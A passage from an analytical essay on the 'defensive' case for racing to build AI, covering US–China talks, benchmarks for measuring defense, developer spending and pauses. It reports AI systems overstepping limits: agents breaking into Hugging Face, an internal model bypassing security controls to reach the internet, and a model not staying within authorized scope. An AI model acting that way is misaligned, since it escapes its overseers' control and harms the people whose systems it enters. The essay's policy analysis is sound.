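His third point matters most for the defensive argument. If capabilities spread within months, a country that drops its safeguards to go faster will soon face the same unsafe technology in other people's hands. He overstates this when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of systems nobody can control. He also objects mainly to dropping safeguards, which is narrower than objecting to speed. Someone could accept strict testing and mandatory DNA screening and still want American developers to stay ahead, and most of his paper would not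 count against that position.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies AI's long-term effects, questions the AI race by distinguishing between people racing and people being in a situation that rewards racing. For example, chess champions may play aggressively in a room where the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are dragging them in isn't a good enough reason to do the same.

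She thinks this matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination. If going fast isn't in the rivals' own interest, they might stop once they understand this. In the race model's terms, she is questioning whether the winner's safety level is high enough for winning to be worth much.

Commenters on Grace's earlier post on the same theme, *Winning the power to lose* (2025), had already raised some of the main replies. Adam Kaufman observed that some people who want faster AI understand the danger and accept it, because they would take an even chance of death for an even chance of a wonderful future. Knight Lee thought the disagreement was mostly about how bad the world would be if another country built superintelligence first. Lee's reply is more relevant here, because someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny could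 open the gates knowing what might be inside. Grace's image doesn't refute that position, but anyone who holds it still has to estimate both dangers.

Matthew Barnett gave a different reason for speed: during a delay, people would die whom new medicines could have saved. Logan Riggs quantified the tradeoff. About 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so for someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to end nearly all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. This is a serious argument, but it would be just as strong if China had no AI developers. People who are persuaded by it should give it as their reason instead of citing national defense.

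### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have been talking while they compete. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade and AI in New York on September 20, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Five days later the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China confirmed both in almost the same words but kept the term "AI".

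Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel like this to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested including events such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick call could stop one side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

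On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

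Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the meeting, but KJZZ reports that he didn't say what they would be or when they would apply. Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, that agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which was in writing but covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

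So far, the talks have produced a commitment to keep talking, an unproven incident channel and a spoken promise about weapons. None of this limits how fast either country trains new models, and Bessent insists that the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

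The talks are still some evidence against assuming that China's position can't change. If Beijing used the channel to report an embarrassing accident at a Chinese developer, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would have to accept some harm to its own interests, which a summit statement doesn't require.

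## Measure whether an investment favors defense

Governments and foundations that want to protect people from AI-assisted attacks can fund many things, from a better patching tool to a new supercomputer, and the people proposing each one will probably call it defensive. An investment counts as differential only if it lowers the cost of defense relative to the cost of attack. Funders rarely know either cost, so they have to estimate both from tests.

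### Four questions

1. How much does the investment add to defense?
2. How much does it add to attack?
3. How much does it add to general capability?
4. What would have happened without it?

Suppose a foundation pays for a tool that helps volunteers repair open-source software, and the work needed to get one fix installed falls from 20 hours to 10. The foundation also hires a security firm to break into test systems, which takes 100 hours without the tool and 90 with it. The tool cuts the time needed for defense by half and the time needed for attack by a tenth, so it favors defense. If the firm's time had fallen to 40 hours, the tool would favor attack, even though the volunteers would see the same savings.

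General capability needs its own measurement because nobody can test every use. If the tool works because its makers improved a model's reasoning, the same improvement may help someone write phishing emails, a use the security firm never tested. Other developers may also copy the method.

People most often forget to ask what would have happened without the investment. If improvements in ordinary models would have cut the volunteers' work to 12 hours anyway, the foundation's investment saved 2 hours, not 10. The most reliable way to find out is to give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the projects that apply and compare them with the other half.

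### The "Safetywashing" method

Safety researchers had already tried to separate specific improvements from general progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether tests of AI safety measure safety or just how capable a model is. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety gains. The equivalent for defense is relabeled acceleration, which means calling general capability work defensive although it favors defense no more than ordinary development does.

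The method starts with a table, B, that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, meaning a standard test. Ren and colleagues rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. They then use principal component analysis to find the set of weights, called PC₁, along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the weighted total serves as a measure of general capability:

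capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

In words, they multiply each of the model's rescaled scores by that test's weight and add up the results. Then they compare these totals with the models' scores on a safety benchmark:

capabilities correlation = corr(capability scores, safety scores)

They use Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100 percent if the order is the same and −100 percent if it is reversed. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80 percent.

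Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models, using 12 capability benchmarks in areas like mathematics, medicine and common sense. The single score captured 70.8 percent of the variation between models. These are some of the correlations they found, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
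| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists written tricks for getting past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. Because ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores rose with general capability, a developer could have raised either one just by training a bigger model. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these figures are out of date.

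The WMDP result is the most relevant one for the defensive argument. As models became more capable in general, their knowledge that would be useful in a cyberattack grew almost in step. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about newer models. GPT-5 knows more than GPT-2, but someone judging potential for harm might rate it worse because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design a weapon.

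### Later studies of general capability

In newer research, one general factor still accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put its share at 79.4 percent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75 percent across 156 models.

The remaining variation can still mislead someone measuring defense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, but cites an analysis with a second factor called "Claudiness", which means strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Such a model would probably repair software better than its general score predicts, and its developer might credit a defensive program for results that come from its coding skill. Anyone measuring repair should therefore adjust for coding skill as well. *Quantifying construct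 validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that principal component analysis doesn't give researchers a testable model of the data, and proposes an alternative that accounts for each AI model's size.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) repeats the analysis for agents, using 41 models from 12 organizations. After adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for about 34 percent of the variation on one safety measure and 57 percent on another. This suggests that developers' choices can move a model away from the trend, which is encouraging for defense.

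### Adjust a defensive score for the trend

The same approach works for defense if we replace the safety benchmark with a test of how well models repair flaws. Suppose a developer says its new model is a defensive investment because it repairs 60 of 100 test flaws, while the old model repaired 40. We plot the repair scores of many other models against their general-capability scores and draw a line through them. The old model was on the line, which predicts a score of 58 for a model as capable as the new one.

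gain specific to the investment = actual score − score the trend predicts = 60 − 58 = 2

So 18 of the 20 points came from general capability, and only 2 are specific to the investment. If models typically score 5 points above or below the line, those 2 points could be chance.

Suppose another team builds a repair tool around the old model and reaches 55. General capability hasn't changed, so the trend still predicts 40, and the other 15 points come from the tool. The tool scores lower than the new model, but its makers have a much better claim to have built something defensive.

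We also have to measure attack in the same way. If the new model scores 52 at breaking into systems and the trend predicts 47, the developer has raised attack 5 points above the trend and repair 2 points above it. Points on two tests aren't directly comparable, so a careful funder would convert both gains into hours or dollars.

A tool can help defenders even if its performance correlates highly with general capability. If a model lets a hospital repair 60 flaws instead of 40, the hospital is better off, whatever the cause, and should use it. The correlation only suggests that ordinary development would have brought much the same gain, and that attackers may be benefiting from the same source.

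A low correlation doesn't prove that a tool favors defense either. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero, and a model trained only to write attacks could also depart from the trend. The result also depends on which models the researcher includes, so a developer could choose a set that makes its product look distinctive.

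### Check what the repair score measures

A trend-adjusted score is unreliable if the underlying test is unreliable. The usual test of a repair is to rerun the input that crashed the program and check whether it still crashes. According to *PatchBench* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark by Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, relying on this check alone inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. A reported score of 60 might therefore correspond to a corrected score of about 33. About one in four of the agents' fixes was a memorized patch, which is little evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw nobody has fixed before.

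*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a defender's job. It has 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The agent gets the code and a description of the likely threats, but not the kind of flaw, its location or the number of places that need fixing. A patch counts only if it stops the attack and the program still works. No single agent was best across all languages or kinds of weakness, so a tool that does well on one company's software may do badly on another's.

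A better test measures both repair and attack on the same software. *BountyBench* (2025) does this with 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running the o3 model, patched 90 percent of the flaws but exploited only 47.5 percent. Custom agents built on similar models were more evenly balanced, so the software around a model may affect whether it helps defenders or attackers more. These results don't show that defense is easier in practice, because the agents patched known flaws in a test and didn't have to get the patches installed.

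### A competition that rewarded repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to make repair the goal of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the systems' code and the competition's records. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers planted most of the flaws so that models couldn't recall known answers.

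A working patch earned 3 to 6 points. Proving that a flaw existed, by supplying an input that crashed the program, earned 1 or 2, and correctly judging whether an automated alert was real earned at most 1. Teams could also gain or lose up to 7 points, depending on whether they linked the evidence about a flaw correctly. Slow answers earned less, and teams with many wrong answers lost part of their total.

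These rules made a large difference to the rankings. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving flaws, but it lost most of its points for patches to a software bug and finished sixth of seven.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

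DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, and compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reports of flaws. But according to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, a successful task could be a crash, a patch, a judgment about an alert or a set of linked evidence. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The cost of repairing a flaw lies between $152 and $8,300, because a repair takes more than one successful task and the higher figure includes seven teams' work on the same flaws.

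### What the competition added

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent. Not all of the improvement was due to DARPA, because commercial AI models also got better that year. DARPA also changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, which held back teams that were better at patching flaws than at finding them.

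For a better comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and to a simple patching agent. Claude Code patched 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in model fees, plus a week of a person's time to check the patches. Of the 43 flaws that the finalists patched, at least one of these simpler agents could patch 27. The other 16 are a rough estimate of what the specialized systems added. This estimate could be too low, because the simpler agents worked under laboratory conditions and didn't have to find the flaws first.

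The best specialized systems also made fewer mistakes. Experts reviewed 53 of Claude Code's patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 (38 percent) were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run without fixing the error that made it run forever. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16 to 21 percent of patches were wrong.

The competition also supports the view that defense benefits from general AI progress. Theori, which came third, relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and the team's leader told Infosecurity Magazine that the system would still work without its non-AI part. But Trail of Bits beat Theori while avoiding the most expensive reasoning models and breaking the work into small steps for cheaper ones, which suggests that good engineering can sometimes substitute for a stronger model.

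### Could attackers use the same systems?

All seven finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for using the systems on important real software, and that teams had found 83 more flaws when that program ended in March 2026. Georgia Tech (2026), whose researchers helped build the winning system, says the team is now working with the Linux Foundation to make such tools practical for ordinary projects.

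Attackers can also download the systems and run only the parts that find flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the designs to generate attacks, or exploit the real flaws found in the competition before users have patched them. They reply that the systems also repair flaws, and that the organizers keep details private until there is a fix or 90 days have passed. That reply is convincing for software whose maintainers fix flaws quickly, but less so for projects with a long backlog.

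The competition's design limits the help it gives attackers. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems both exploited and patched flaws, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report on its system. The newer contest required only a crash, not a working exploit, and turning a crash into control of someone's computer can take much more work. To measure the remaining risk, DARPA could pay a security firm to attack test software, first with the released systems and then with an ordinary coding agent. If the released systems save the firm little time, there is a strong case for calling the program differential.

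### Five investments compared

The table gives results that would count for or against calling five common investments differential.

| Investment | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Skilled attackers fail against the verified software and can't easily go around it | Attackers get in just as often through unverified parts |
| Memory-safe rewriting | Serious flaws fall more than in similar code that nobody rewrote | New kinds of errors replace the old ones |
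| Automated repair | Maintainers install more correct fixes than they would with an ordinary coding agent | The tool speeds up attackers more than repairs |
| General model for vetted defenders | Defenders with access install more fixes than similar ones still waiting | The model leaks, or attackers get an equivalent before repairs finish |
| Larger training run | Repair beats the trend by more than attack does | Repair and attack both follow the trend |

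Formal verification gives attackers very little help. An attacker who reads a correct proof that a program never leaks its keys learns only that this attack won't work, although a failed proof can point to a flaw. But proofs take a lot of work. The 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that work. A proof also covers only the properties its writers specified, so it won't stop a thief who has an employee's password.

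Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent whole classes of mistakes, including missing length checks. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, which is much cheaper than rewriting old code. A share can fall because other flaws have increased, so a funder should also ask for the number of memory errors.

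Automated repair is harder to classify because a tool usually has to understand a flaw to fix it. The best sign that a repair tool favors defense is a large advantage over general agents at fixing flaws. *Prism* (2026) describes a specialized system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from DARPA's competition, 27 to 70 percentage points more than the systems its developers compared it with. If Prism needs a human or another program to find the flaw first, it probably helps defenders more than attackers.

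Giving vetted defenders access to a general model may favor defense even though the model itself does not. Counts of flaws found, which make up many of Project Glasswing's results, can't show whether it does, because the same defenders might have repaired just as much with an older model and more staff. A developer could test this cheaply by admitting a random half of qualified applicants first and comparing their repairs with those of the applicants still waiting.

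The case for favoring defense is weakest for a larger training run, which is meant to raise general capability, so we should expect attack and repair to improve together. A developer could disprove this by publishing results that compare the model's attack and repair abilities with the trend. It could also argue that defenders will use the model first, but that depends on who gets access rather than on the training run itself.

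### When defensive work advances general capability

Some critics object that these distinctions fail in practice because defensive work also makes AI more capable. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money to build stronger models.

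Pachocki gives it as an example of how alignment and general progress have been intertwined. Ren and colleagues also found that some benchmarks closely track capability, including MT-Bench, which measures whether people like a model's answers.

A supporter of faster development could reply that this is why defense needs general progress. A utility can't trust an agent with its network if the agent doesn't follow instructions, and a model that can't understand a program can't repair it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that properly measuring AI's attacking skills is the essential first step toward improving its defenses. That seems right, though measuring a model's skill at attack is different from training it to attack better.

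The reply shows that some general progress was necessary, but not that every further gain is worth having early. Defenders already have much of the progress they need, since the 2025 finalists repaired most of the planted flaws with models now more than a year old. Targeted work can also improve on the general trend. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that training aimed at safe behavior made agents much less vulnerable than general progress alone would predict.

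A defensive project can be worthwhile even if it also advances general AI capability, but its supporters should measure how much it does so. Suppose a new training method makes a repair tool much better and also brings the next frontier model forward by a month. That may be acceptable if the tool saves defenders six months of repairs. If it saves them only a week, the project has mostly sped up AI in general.

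## Compare the words with spending and conduct

Tests of repair and attack can show what an investment does, but not how much a developer cares about defense compared with its other aims. Those priorities matter because outsiders have to take many of the developer's promises on trust. Its spending and past decisions are some evidence of whether it will keep them.

### Build a ledger

A useful record of a developer's support for defense counts only the money, computing power, staff and access that the developer would stop providing if it gave up on defense. This includes free security scans for a water utility but not a training run for a general model, because the developer would want that model for its paying customers anyway.

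Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Its annualized revenue at the time was over $30 billion, so the credits were about 0.33 percent of that revenue and the donations about 0.013 percent.

Credits cost a company less than their face value. If Anthropic spends 40 cents to provide a dollar's worth of use, the full $100 million in credits costs it $40 million. "Up to" also means that partners may use less than the full amount. Credits can also bring in business, since a partner that builds its security work around a free model may later pay for it.

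Annualized revenue also differs from booked revenue. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, so $2.5 billion in one month becomes $30 billion a year. A fast-growing company will have booked much less than that over the previous 12 months, so the same donations would be a larger share of its booked revenue. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its public accounts should now allow a better calculation.

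The ledger also leaves out internal defensive work. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. This work primarily protects Anthropic, but it also helps preserve defenders' head start, which they could lose if someone stole a model.

How Anthropic divided its contribution may matter more than the total. It gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and $100 million in credits, 25 times the cash. Since a shortage of people holds back open-source repairs, Anthropic might have done more good by offering $90 million in credits and $14 million in cash.

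On September 3, OpenAI made a larger commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, promising $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. The program is for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits and help after attacks on American water systems.

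If OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was between $40 billion and $70 billion, roughly the range in press reports at the time, its $1 billion commitment would be 1.4 to 2.5 percent of that revenue, at least four times Anthropic's share. It would be 2.9 to 5 percent of six months' revenue. Anthropic set no deadline for its credits, so we can't adjust its figure in the same way. OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret because a subsidy may be only a discount. If a utility pays $50,000 for access with a list price of $100,000, OpenAI could count either the discount or the full price toward the $1 billion.

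OpenAI made the pledge a week after it and more than 100 other companies signed the August open letter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). The letter asked frontier developers to provide access and hands-on help, so in this case OpenAI's spending matches what it said.

| Entry | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
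| Money | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support |
| Computing power for defense | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff | Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more moving | Not stated |
| Access | More than 50 organizations in April, about 150 more in June | 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September |
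| Repairs | 629 known patches in open-source software by November | Fixes for several flaws that European agencies found |

The engineers Anthropic is moving will mostly work on making its own models safer and harder to steal. Moving them is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes the risks of its own models seriously than that it is protecting water utilities.

The information missing from the table matters more than the differences between its columns. Neither company's announcement gives the share of its computing power reserved for defenders, how many of the credits defenders have used, or the cost of its next frontier model. A $100 million defensive program would equal 1 percent of the training cost of a $10 billion model, but 10 percent for a $1 billion model. A developer that gives defense as a main reason for training the model should be willing to publish the cost of both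 the model and the defensive program.

Companies also publish activity figures that look like results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, a month. That shows heavy use, but NATO's networks could have as many flaws as before. OpenAI also held a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half the American population, a figure that Help Net Security notes measures only attendance.

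OpenAI gives some better evidence in the same post, where it describes actual protection, though the numbers are small. The EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's CERT Polska used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

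### Pauses and changed commitments

A company with a large defensive budget may still develop AI as fast as it can. We can learn more from what the company does when speed is profitable but isn't needed for defense.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a later letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 promise and demanded that developers pause.

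Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this change, since a pause does little good if a more reckless company takes the lead. But the new policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its position in a race, and a company can nearly always say that its competitors are close. The policy also removes a commitment that outsiders could have held Anthropic to.

Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway, delaying pretraining of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Dario Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks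 "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

On those figures, a company would give up almost half of a three-month lead over its nearest rival, or 12 to 23 percent of a 6- to 12-month lead over China. Anthropic evidently thought defenders could wait six weeks for its next model. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the defensive argument, from a company that often makes that argument.

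The pause may set Anthropic back less than it seems. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects will continue and make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done without a pause. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An outside evaluator could settle the question with records of how Anthropic used its computers in December.

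Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. In the same essay, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require of everyone.

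OpenAI has paused more than once, mostly after something went wrong. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

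Sanders's letter also quotes OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place. The release of Astra doesn't necessarily break that promise, because OpenAI could say the safeguards were ready, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are strong enough.

Later in September, an internal OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported on September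 28.

Seven weeks after that report, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a headline in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The newer version may well have fixed the problem. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which tests GPT-6.1 failed, how GPT-6.2 did on them, and what conditions OpenAI set for resuming training. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can say it has met.

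These pauses count against the view that talk of defense and safety is only a pretext, because a company using it that way would avoid losing months to its rivals. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence than OpenAI's, since no incident forced it. But both companies have other reasons to look careful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and may push for new AI rules. If we began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere, and we think a sincere company is twice as likely as an insincere one to make such a delay, we should now put the chance that it is sincere at about 67 percent. If either company resumes scaling without publishing its conditions, we should lower our estimate of its sincerity.

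### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Both companies have also proposed limits for the whole industry. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints, where a model with a given level of capability would need evidence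 of specific safety properties before it could advance.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. Defenders could use the same time for repairs.

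In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and powers to slow the frontier. He still made the defensive argument, writing that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best tools against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. He also rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

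Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages competitors to copy its speed as well as its precautions. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's answer would show how much of his case for continuing depends on adversaries. If he would still refuse a pause, fear of authoritarian states isn't his decisive reason.

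### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, who had called defense the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, proposed a shared ceiling on development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. At each point in a passage, a model assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

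log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

A lower loss is better. If the model gives the right token a probability of 25 percent, its loss is about 1.39 using natural logarithms. At 50 percent, the loss is about 0.69.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores for its models on internal code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37 percent and 40 percent, respectively. Pachocki says transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. He expects more to emerge at 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent.

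He wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning. He didn't set a first limit or a date. Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

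A limit like this would be hard to apply. Developers use different training data and test sets, and Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different labs' scores are not directly comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between those releases.

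The proposal still matters to the defensive argument because Pachocki is willing to hold back future defensive tools until developers can monitor them. Defenders would lose little if every developer stopped at the same level, but their head start would shrink if only American companies stopped.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cite defense against cyber threats as one benefit. NDTV Profit reports them saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. A company can endorse all of this without delaying anything until somebody chooses the first limit.

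More details of these proposals emerged in early December, but there was no agreed limit. UA.News reported on December 3 that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. This commitment is better than a fixed six-week delay because it depends on a result, but it would be better still if Anthropic published the standard it has to meet.

### When the developer's own model is the attacker

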